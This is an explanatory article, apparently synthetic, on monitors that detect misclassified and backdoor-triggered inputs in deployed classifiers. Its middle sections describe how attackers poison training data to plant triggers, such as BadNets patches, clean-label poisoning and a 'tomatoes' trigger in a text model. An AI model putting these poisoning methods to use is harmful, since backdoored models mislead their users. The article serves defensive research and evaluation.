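# Automatic detection of misclassified and backdoor-triggered inputs in deployed classifiers

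## What are misclassification bugs and backdoor-triggered inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "stop sign" for a photograph or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on large sets of labelled examples. Once deployed, a classifier receives inputs that nobody has labelled, and it misclassifies some of them, meaning that its prediction differs from the input's true label. Many misclassifications come from ordinary faults in the model. Others occur because an attacker has planted a backdoor, which makes the model predict a label the attacker chose (the target label) whenever the input contains a certain pattern or change (the trigger). Inputs that contain the trigger are called triggered inputs, and all others are called clean. A monitor is a second program that runs beside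 the classifier and decides whether to raise an alarm for each input.

### From input to label

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights and constants. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, split an image classifier into a backbone and a head. The backbone computes the features, the numbers that the last layer before the output produces from the input. The head turns these into logits, which are raw scores, one for each class. In the simplest head the logit of class *i* is a weighted sum of the features *h* plus a constant:

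$$z_i = w_i^\top h + b_i$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. That largest value, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), often serves as a confidence score.

Softmax uses an exponential to turn logits into probabilities, so modest differences between logits can produce high confidence. If three classes have logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Raising the first logit to 6 increases that class's probability to about 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of the unwarranted confidence they saw to this exponential. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was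 91%. Softmax also cannot assign probability to "none of these". *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that is shown a cactus and has to output cat or dog.

### Why nobody sees the failures

During development, engineers count a classifier's mistakes by comparing its predictions with known labels, but the inputs it receives in use have no known labels. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a test input *x* as failing if the model's prediction differs from *O(x)*, the oracle's answer. Engineers who already had *O* would have had no reason to train a model to approximate it.

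People can act as the oracle by labelling inputs by hand, but Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, describe this as expensive and slow enough to hold up quality assurance. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, add that operational data are typically large in volume as well as unlabelled. The usual workaround is to use some other signal in place of the true answer, which *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) calls a "pseudo" oracle.

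Every monitor is a pseudo-oracle of this sort. Its job is easier than the classifier's, because it only has to judge whether an answer is suspect and need not supply the right one. (With two classes the jobs coincide: whoever knows that the answer is wrong knows the right answer.)

### One mistake, or the same mistake again and again

A misclassification bug is a repeatable fault in a model that causes one or more misclassifications. A wrong answer on one photograph may be an instance of such a bug or a fluke of that photograph. A bug that affects a whole class or a recognisable group of inputs is a systematic error.

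In *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019) contrast an error on a single image, such as mistaking a particular skier for part of a mountain, with a higher likelihood of error across a group, such as dark-skinned people. Their real-world example of the second is Google's photo app, which in 2015 tagged pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas. They trace such faults to an imperfect model structure or inadequate training data.

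The same paper later lists the skier error, "Google Photo confuses skier and mountain", among the class-level bugs. Both descriptions can be right, because a single picture cannot show which kind of mistake it is. Tian and colleagues look for two kinds of class-level bug with a tool called DeepInspect, which compares the neurons that each class activates. In a confusion error, the model mixes up two classes far more often than its overall error rate would suggest. In a bias error, the model's results differ between two related groups. For example, one network they tested often labelled a man holding a baby as a woman. It still labelled some men with babies correctly, so the bug is visible only in the error rates.

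A monitor evaluates inputs one at a time, so it can flag instances of a systematic error without showing that they are related. Someone has to group the alarms afterwards to identify the error they share.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The first case is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and either hires someone to train it or downloads a trained model. The user tests the model on held-out images before accepting it, so the attacker needs a model that passes this test and misbehaves only on inputs the attacker chooses.

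They poisoned the training data by copying a random share of the images, adding the trigger to each copy, and giving the copies the label that the attacker wanted. They then trained the model as usual. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. In one version of the attack, the model classified more than 99% of triggered digits as the next digit up, as intended, and its average error on clean digits was slightly lower than that of a model trained without poisoned data. In the version that turned one chosen digit into another, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The user's validation set contains only clean images, so testing on it doesn't reveal the backdoor.

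The second experiment used US traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The model misclassified about 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

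The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs that the classifier gives the target label. It measures the strength of the attack, not the performance of a monitor. At a success rate of 90%, the attack fails on 10% of triggered inputs, but a good monitor may flag those too.

The older BadNets attack uses poisoned images with wrong labels, which someone inspecting the training set might notice. This is called dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. Earlier clean-label attacks with a fixed trigger and no optimisation did poorly when the attacker could alter only a few images. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports an attack success rate of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) after poisoning 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set. Gu and colleagues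 had noted that BadNets worked with as little as 10% of the training set poisoned.

### Kinds of trigger

A patch is the simplest trigger. Yu and colleagues write it as

$$\hat{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where *x* is the clean image, *p* the patch and *m* a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere; the symbol ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch simply replaces what was there.

A blended pattern covers the whole image at low strength, like a watermark, so the mask in the formula takes a small fractional value everywhere. A warping trigger is a slight distortion of the image, with no added pattern. With an input-specific trigger, a fixed function computes a different pattern, and sometimes a different position, for each image. In text, the trigger may be a character, a word, a sentence or a style of writing. Attackers can also use ordinary objects, such as glasses on a face.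 Some backdoors work on inputs of every class, and others only on inputs from one source class.

Because of these differences, a defence's good score against a simple patch, such as a yellow square, is weak evidence that it will work against a warp. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most used simple, visible patches and dirty-label attacks in their tests. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When they tried a selection of the defences on harder data and stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

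### Two neighbours: strange inputs and adversarial examples

An out-of-distribution input, such as the cactus, comes from a different source than the training data. The cactus is not misclassified in the strict sense, because no label on the list is correct. A model can also classify an out-of-distribution input correctly, as when one trained on daylight photographs recognises a dog at night.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model misclassifies it. A backdoor attacker instead changes the model first and afterwards needs only to apply the trigger to an input. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, point out that crafting adversarial examples requires knowledge of the classifier or a good imitation of it, while poisoning the data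 requires only a way to get samples into the training set. They also see no obvious way to use detectors of adversarial examples against backdoors.

Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, although a deployed monitor encounters them all in the same stream of inputs. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) describes research on misclassified, out-of-distribution, adversarial and corrupted inputs as four fields, each with its own literature.

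### The hard case: backdoors that nobody planted

Gu and colleagues called adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models and distinguished them from backdoors. That distinction has since become hard to maintain. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 clean models from trusted sources for triggers and found 315, with at least one in every model. Their search starts from a small set of clean images and adjusts a candidate trigger until the model gives most of them the target label, while keeping the trigger no larger than those of known planted backdoors.

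One of these triggers is a patch that covers 0.9% of the picture. When it was pasted on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier assigned 93.82% of them to a single target class. The planted patch used for comparison was about five times as large. Adding the single word "tomatoes" made a model that judges film reviews misclassify 90% of the test reviews. Warping triggers were less effective, with an average success rate of 31.5% on clean CIFAR-10 models.

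An earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), used the term "natural backdoors". Tao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the training data. Triggers they built on three models mostly worked on other models trained on the same images, often with success rates above 70%.

A natural backdoor is a bug in the model, since nobody put it there, but an input that exploits it is hostile, since somebody pasted the patch. Natural backdoors could also be classed as adversarial examples that work on many inputs at once. Tao and colleagues resist this because the established form of those examples allows only small pixel changes and has no fixed target label, which is a fair but slight distinction.

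For detection, the name given to natural triggers matters less than the lack of poisoned training data to find. Monitors designed for planted triggers also do badly on natural ones. STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the classification stays the same, missed at least 20% of the inputs with a natural all-class patch on 16 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that a planted trigger is foreign to the normal data, whereas a natural one uses features the model learned from normal data and so blends in with the overlaid images.

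### Why one score seldom catches both

Classifiers tend to make ordinary errors with low confidence and to misclassify triggered inputs with high confidence. This is much of the reason it is hard to catch both with one monitor.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found the first half of the contrast in image, text and speech tasks, where wrong predictions tended to have a lower MSP than correct ones. But they also wrote that classifiers often "fail silently", and the wrong predictions still had an average MSP of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on MNIST.

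The second half follows from how poisoning works. The poisoned examples share a trigger and a label but little else, so training drives up the target logit whenever the trigger appears. For the attack to work, that logit has to exceed all the others, whatever else is in the picture. *Confidence Matters* (2022) reports that an effective backdoor usually needs high confidence on the poisoned training data, which is consistent with the 95% confidence on the stop sign with the Post-it. Triggered predictions are also unusually hard to change. *SCALE-UP* (2023) reports that they stayed much more consistent than clean ones when all the pixel values were amplified, and *IBD-PSC* (2024) reports that their confidence was similarly stable when some of the model's parameters were amplified instead.

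A monitor that raises an alarm whenever confidence falls below 90% catches many ordinary errors but misses the stop sign, because the classifier is confident in that wrong prediction. Flagging high-confidence predictions instead does not help, because most correct predictions are confident too. A monitor for triggers needs another signal, such as that unusual stability, which ordinary errors near the boundary between two classes rarely show.

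Both halves of the contrast are only tendencies. *Confidence Matters* acknowledges that an attacker can lower the confidence by tuning the share of poisoned data. Yu and colleagues warn that checks on inputs may confuse triggered behaviour with the model's natural uncertainty.

### Where a defender can look

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in the inputs that arrive during use. To check training data, the defender often trains a network on the suspect set and then looks for a class whose features fall into two separate groups. Training data checks require access to the data, which the user of a downloaded model lacks. They also miss backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, which can now take less than 100 milliseconds, according to Yu and colleagues.

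Checks on the trained model need no training data. For every pair of classes, Xiang and colleagues search for the smallest change that moves most images of one class into the other. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. Yu and colleagues feed random features into the model's head and flag the model if its predictions concentrate on one class. Among more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, they flagged 99.03% of the backdoored models and 2.11% of the clean ones. Such checks can lead a user to discard a model, but they don't identify which inputs carry a trigger or help with ordinary errors.

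A detector in a deployed classifier checks each input as it arrives. Xiang and colleagues call this the "in-flight" scenario and wrote in 2020 that they knew of no backdoor defences for it. Yu and colleagues now list several families of such defences. The detector has to work within the time the application allows. It commonly uses a clean reference set, made up of inputs known to carry no trigger, to learn what normal inputs look like and to set its thresholds. After an alarm, the system can pass the input to a person or withhold its answer, which Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) call rejection or "don't know" in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*.

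### How to measure a monitor

Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 inputs and gets 500 wrong, and a monitor raises 1,350 alarms. The counts are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct prediction | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The **detection rate** is the share of failures that raise an alarm (400 of 500, or 80%). The **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct predictions that raise an alarm (950 of 9,500, or 10%). **Precision** is the share of alarms that point to a real failure (400 of 1,350, or about 30%). It falls as failures become rarer, even if the monitor stays the same. **Coverage** is the share of inputs whose prediction the system accepts without an alarm (8,650 of 10,000, or 86.5%). **Selective risk** is the error rate among those accepted predictions (100 of 8,650, or about 1.2%),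 compared with 5% without the monitor.

For backdoors, the rows become "triggered" and "clean", and the detection rate and false-alarm rate are calculated the same way. Many papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Readers have to check which class counts as positive, because it can vary even within one paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for instance, report some results with correct predictions as the positive class and others with errors as the positive class.

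All five numbers depend on the threshold the monitor's owner sets, but **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failure as more suspicious than a random non-failure. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct predictions score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even a high AUROC does not determine how many false alarms a usable threshold will produce.

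Papers on testing also use "coverage" in other ways. In some, it means the share of failures caught, which is the detection rate. In others, it means the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates, and Tian and colleagues call their own measure a "neuron-coverage metric". Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that a few test inputs can push some of these metrics to their maximum, so a test set can reach full coverage in that sense and still miss most of the failures.

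## How well does a classifier's own confidence reveal its errors?

Classifiers tend to be less confident in their ordinary errors, so the simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever confidence falls below a threshold. This monitor needs only the classifier's output, so it takes almost no computing time and works on a downloaded model. In 2026 tests on everyday photographs, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction about nine times out of ten. Confidence is worse at detecting errors on medical scans, and worse than chance at detecting adversarial examples.

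### Six scores from the same logits

The logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the MSP is 0.844. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits, here 2. (Some papers use the gap between the two largest probabilities instead, here 0.730.) Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

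For this prediction the three terms are 0.143, 0.248 and 0.133, which add up to an entropy of 0.524. The entropy would be 0 if one class had all the probability, and about 1.10 if the three classes had equal shares.

The maximum logit is simply 4. The energy combines all the logits without turning them into probabilities:

$$E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

That gives −4.17 here, and a higher energy suggests an error. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues describe the last score, DOCTOR, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*. It flags a prediction when the estimated odds of a misclassification exceed a threshold. One version estimates the chance of a correct answer as the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives odds of 0.376. Another version uses the MSP as that chance, which gives odds of 0.185, and ranks predictions exactly as MSP does.

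| Score | Value for logits 4, 2, 1 | Value for logits 14, 12, 11 | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.844 | 0.844 | low |
| Margin | 2 | 2 | low |
| Entropy | 0.524 | 0.524 | high |
| DOCTOR (squared probabilities) | 0.376 | 0.376 | high |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 14 | low |
| Energy | −4.17 | −14.17 | high |

With two classes, MSP, margin, entropy and DOCTOR always rank predictions in the same order, because each depends only on the size of the gap between the two logits. With more classes they can disagree. For example, probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% have the same MSP as 50%, 25% and 25%, but margin rates the first prediction as less reliable because its top two probabilities are closer, while entropy rates the second as less reliable because its probabilities are more spread out.

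Adding 10 to every logit changes the maximum logit and the energy but none of the probabilities. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the maximum logit plus the energy (4 − 4.17 = −0.17), so the overall level of the logits cancels out. That level may help to recognise an unfamiliar input, but it does not affect which known class the model predicts.

### Calibration and ranking

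A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A monitor, however, mostly needs errors to have lower confidence scores than correct predictions, and AUROC measures how well the scores rank them this way.

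Suppose a classifier gives each of eight correct predictions a confidence of 99.9% and each of two errors a confidence of 98%. It is overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.5% and an accuracy of 80%. But a threshold at 99% separates all the errors from the correct predictions, so the AUROC is 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors.

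Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, provides a real example. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 and checked it on 1,000 images that he had kept out of training. Its mean MSP was 0.981, which would suggest about 19 errors. It made 76, for an accuracy of 92.4%. Yet on the 10,000 test images MSP ranked the errors with an AUROC of 0.923. The same experiment shows that calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. When Gogulapati added a distance between features to a score built from MSP and entropy, the calibration error fell from 0.0261 to 0.0192, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.924 to 0.881. (He cautions against reading much into the calibration difference, since it rests on few errors.)

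The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number before the softmax. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that this leaves the ranking by MSP unchanged. That is true for two classes but only approximately true for more. For example, dividing the logits by 2 lowers the MSP of a prediction with probabilities of 63%, 18.5% and 18.5% to 48%, but lowers the MSP of one with 52%, 48% and 0% only to 51%, so their ranking reverses. Across the four datasets Kalita and Singh used, though, temperature scaling changed the average AUROC by at most 0.001.

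### Risk at every level of coverage

AUROC leaves out how many errors the classifier makes in the first place. A risk-coverage curve includes them. To draw one, sort the predictions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and record the error rate among those accepted so far. Here are ten predictions with errors at ranks 3 and 9:

| Accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
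|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.200 |

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the bottom row, about 0.164, and lower is better. With two errors in ten, the best possible ranking puts the errors at ranks 9 and 10, for an AURC of about 0.031. The difference, about 0.133, is the excess AURC, the part that a better ranking could remove.

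Raw AURC is misleading for comparing confidence scores when two models differ in accuracy. A model with two errors in ten and a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.031, while a model with one error in ten, imperfectly ranked at position 9, has an AURC of 0.021. Someone choosing a complete system may rightly prefer the second model because it makes fewer errors, but its lower AURC wrongly suggests that its confidence scores are better. Excess AURC orders the scores correctly, with 0 for the first model and 0.011 for the second.

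For a large test set with error rate *r*, the best possible area is

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{best}} = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Gogulapati's network had an error rate of 7.08%, so its best possible area was about 0.0026. MSP achieved 0.0086. A random ranking would score about 0.0708, the same as the error rate.

Confident errors also dominate AURC. In the example with ten predictions, the error at rank 3 accounts for 87% of the area, because it raises the risk when few predictions have been accepted. Traub and colleagues proposed the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) in 2024 to correct this. It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. The ten values become 0 twice, 0.1 six times and 0.2 twice, so the AUGRC is 0.10. The error at rank 3 contributes 0.08 and the error at rank 9 contributes 0.02. Each step down the ranking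 reduces an error's contribution by the same amount. One can read AUGRC as the chance that an input is misclassified and accepted, averaged over all levels of coverage.

AUGRC also depends on accuracy. Its best possible value here is 0.03, and the excess over that value, 0.07, equals (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate, or 0.4375 × 0.8 × 0.2. Comparing models with different accuracies therefore still requires the excess or the AUROC alongside AUGRC.

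### MSP is hard to beat

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues used ordinary errors, corrupted images and unknown classes to compare scores from several lines of research, and plain MSP performed best overall. Li, Sha and colleagues cite that benchmark in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) as evidence that progress in detecting out-of-distribution inputs does not necessarily improve error detection.

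Newer tests point the same way. Kalita and Singh took four image networks pretrained on ImageNet, gave each a new output layer for each of four datasets, and averaged the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, compared scores on HMDB51, a set of video clips of human actions. The figures are AUROCs for separating errors from correct predictions:

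| Score | Kalita and Singh, four image datasets | Liu and colleagues, HMDB51 | Gogulapati, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.923 |
| Margin | 0.874 | – | – |
| Entropy | 0.870 | 0.879 | 0.923 |
| DOCTOR | – | 0.884 | – |
| Maximum logit | 0.804 | 0.857 | – |
| Energy | 0.784 | 0.850 | – |

The choice among MSP, margin, entropy and DOCTOR hardly matters. Gogulapati found that MSP and entropy ranked his test images in almost the same order, and resampling the images gave no clear evidence of a difference in AUROC. Maximum logit and energy are usually worse at revealing errors. On photographs of natural and urban scenes, Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 0.686 for energy and 0.892 for MSP. They attribute the gap to the new output layers, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated. Liu and colleagues found an exception on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of kitchen videos, where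 all five scores they tested were within half a percentage point of one another and maximum logit was narrowly the best.

Error counts make an AUROC of 0.923 easier to interpret. Gogulapati's network made 708 errors on 10,000 images, and only 8 of them were among the 5,000 predictions with the highest MSP. If the monitor raises an alarm on the 1,000 least confident predictions, it catches 425 errors, for a detection rate of 60%, a precision of 42.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The other 283 errors go undetected, and the error rate among accepted predictions is 3.1%. These figures come from a single training run, so another run could give somewhat different ones.

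A confidence threshold misses errors made with high confidence, and confidence scores are worse at separating errors from correct predictions within this high-confidence group. In each of Kalita and Singh's runs, about 600 predictions had a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of at least 0.90, and about 15 of those were wrong. Among these predictions, the margin had an AUROC of only 0.773. AUROC over all predictions is also lower on harder data. On OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans that their networks classified with 62% to 65% accuracy, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.778.

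Attacks can make a classifier's confidence misleading. Kalita and Singh altered test images for 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. When they used maximum softmax probability (MSP) to tell the altered images from the clean ones, the AUROC was 0.37, worse than chance, because the classifiers tended to be more confident on the altered images.

### Scoring errors and outliers together

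A user would want to reject out-of-distribution inputs as well as misclassified ones, so Li and colleagues use two scores, each with its own threshold. One score, often a published outlier detector, measures how closely the input resembles the training data. The other, usually MSP, estimates how likely the prediction is to be correct. The system accepts a prediction only if it passes both thresholds, and every accepted outlier counts as an error.

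They measure the result in two ways. DS-AURC (DS for "double scoring") is the area under a risk-coverage curve that uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, where coverage refers only to in-distribution inputs. DS-F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted predictions that are correct and the share of in-distribution inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, calculated at the pair of thresholds that makes this mean highest.

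Adding an outlier score helped most when the outliers looked very different from the training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best added score reduced the area from 0.368 for MSP alone to 0.313 when the outliers were images such as digits and textures. With outliers from similar photograph collections, the area only fell from 0.203 to 0.196. On ImageNet, it fell from 0.098 to 0.077 for very different outliers and from 0.241 to 0.226 for similar ones.

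Some of this gain is automatic. If the researcher picks thresholds using the test labels, the best pair can never do worse than the best single threshold, because the second threshold can be set to reject nothing. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they picked the thresholds on a mix of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 and applied them to a mix of CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Using both scores gave an F1 of 26.0, against 24.4 for MSP alone and 24.9 for the outlier score alone. The best pair for the test data would have scored 31.9, so picking thresholds on a different kind of outlier lowered F1 by almost six points.

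### Training a classifier to be less sure of its errors

Another approach is to change the classifier so that its confidence becomes more informative. An early example is ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues published in 2019. It adds a small network that takes the features from the layer before the logits and estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* class. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the second class is correct, the MSP is 0.84 but the true-class probability is only 0.11, which would expose the error. The true class is unknown in deployment, so the small network has to learn to predict this probability from labelled examples. A good classifier makes few errors to learn from, especially on images that it has fitted almost perfectly.

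SURE+, the training recipe of Li and colleagues, has no separate confidence network. It adds two losses to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RegMixup}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RegPixMix}}$$

The RegMixup term trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which discourages full confidence on inputs that fall between classes. The RegPixMix term mixes images with textures but keeps the original label. The optimiser also favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and the final model uses a running average of the weights from training. The monitor can then use the ordinary maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its confidence score.

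With MSP as the score, SURE+ reduced the AURC on CIFAR-100 from 0.0616 to 0.0394. It also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, which alone lowers the best possible AURC from about 0.028 to 0.018. A little under half of the improvement therefore comes from making fewer errors, and the rest from ranking them better. The older SURE recipe had reached 0.0446, and about three quarters of the further progress came with the texture mixing. Removing the loss that SURE had included to train the ranking directly changed the AURC from 0.0447 to 0.0437, which is within the variation between runs.

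Adaptive confidence regularization (ACR), the method of Liu and colleagues, is for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as video frames and a map of the motion between them. Each kind has its own small classifier, and a fused classifier makes the final prediction. Liu and colleagues noticed that the fused confidence fell below that of at least one single-input classifier much more often when the final prediction was wrong. They penalise such drops during training:

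$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{acl}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0, c_1 - c) + \max(0, c_2 - c)\big]$$

Here *c* is the fused confidence, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the confidences of the single-input classifiers. If *c* = 0.6, *c*₁ = 0.9 and *c*₂ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.15.

The penalty targets a warning sign of error, and training can reduce the penalty by raising the fused confidence or by lowering the confidence of the overconfident single-input classifier. Liu and colleagues argue that when the fused prediction is wrong, the classification loss keeps the fused confidence from rising, so training lowers the single-input confidence instead. Consistent with this, on HMDB51 the penalty reduced the average fused confidence in wrong predictions from 0.80 to 0.63, while the average in correct predictions rose from 0.95 to 0.96. ACR also creates artificial failures by swapping part of the features between the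 two inputs, and teaches the network to assign some of the probability for these to an extra "outlier" class, which is not used after training.

On HMDB51, ACR raised the AUROC from 0.883 to 0.920. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate rose from 48% to 58%. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so most of the fall in AURC, from 0.0296 to 0.0200, came from better ranking. On Kinetics-600, a larger set of action videos, the detection rate at the same false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 44%. On HAC, a smaller set, it rose from 33% (13 of 39 errors) to 61% (20 of 33), but with so few errors, a few videos could change these percentages a lot.

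A training method that helps on one dataset may not help on another. Li and colleagues found that RegMixup alone reduced the AURC, where lower is better, from 0.0616 to 0.0517 on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on HAC from 82.1% to 83.5% but lowered the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.828. Better accuracy therefore does not guarantee more informative confidence.

Retraining also takes far more computation than adding a score afterwards. Gogulapati needed 47 minutes on one graphics processor to train his small network. The network then took 0.268 milliseconds per image, and computing a combined score took another 0.008 milliseconds. SURE+ needs the training data, 200 passes through it for CIFAR-100, and extra computation at each step for its additional losses and its optimiser. ACR needs a classifier for each kind of input and, in the published tests, 50 passes through the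 data. Both methods produce a new model with different predictions, so its owner has to validate it again. Running the new model takes little computation, because both methods still take their confidence from a single pass through the network.

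## What do monitors that read the internal layers add?

A monitor can also examine the values that the classifier's layers compute on the way to an answer, without changing the classifier. In 2021 tests on small image classifiers, one such monitor, SelfChecker, caught about 60% of errors with few false alarms, but nobody compared it with a simple confidence threshold. A 2026 study of larger classifiers made that comparison for other internal measurements and found that most of them repeat what the maximum softmax probability (MSP) already shows. The best combination improved on MSP almost everywhere, but usually by less than one percentage point of AUROC.

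### SelfChecker: a vote among the layers

Kaya and colleagues found in 2019 that a network sometimes reaches the right answer at an inner layer, then changes to a wrong one by the last layer. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) builds a monitor on this finding. In the paper's example, a network with three convolutional layers misread a handwritten 6 as a 1. The first layer's features looked most like those of a 1, but the second and third layers' features looked like those of a 6.

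To set up SelfChecker, its owner runs the training images through the finished network and records the features at every layer, separately for each class. For each combination of layer and class, SelfChecker estimates how densely the training images fill each region of the feature space. It does this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training example and adds the curves up. For a single feature, the estimated density at *x* is

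$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the training values, *K* is the bell curve and *h* sets its width. If *h* is too large the estimate blurs real differences, and if it is too small the estimate follows every accident of the sample.

For each new image, SelfChecker computes the image's density under each class at each layer and takes the class with the highest density as that layer's inferred class. In the example above, the inferred classes at the three layers are 1, 6 and 6.

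Only some layers are useful, and these differ from class to class. During set-up, SelfChecker therefore tries every combination of layers on labelled validation images for each class the network can predict, and keeps the one with the highest F1 (the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision). A network with 8 layers has 255 combinations, and one with 20 has over a million. In use, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm if at least half of the selected layers disagree with the network's answer.

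A second vote then produces the advice, an alternative label. It uses other combinations of layers, also selected on the validation images, and gives more weight to common confusions, such as mistaking a 1 for a 7. SelfChecker cancels any alarm from the first vote if the second vote's label matches the network's answer, and raises an alarm if the label differs, even if the first vote raised none. For a 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this step cut the false-alarm rate from 3.5% to 1.0%, but the detection rate also fell from 55% to 52%.

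Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of network and image set. On average, it raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. The detection rate ranged from 42% for a small network on Fashion-MNIST to 84% for a larger one on CIFAR-100. Two other monitors did worse on the same networks. Dissector, which trains extra classifiers on the inner layers, caught 60.13% of errors but had a 7.7% false-alarm rate. ConfidNet, the small add-on network that estimates the probability of the true class, caught 54.30% with a 4.0% false-alarm rate.

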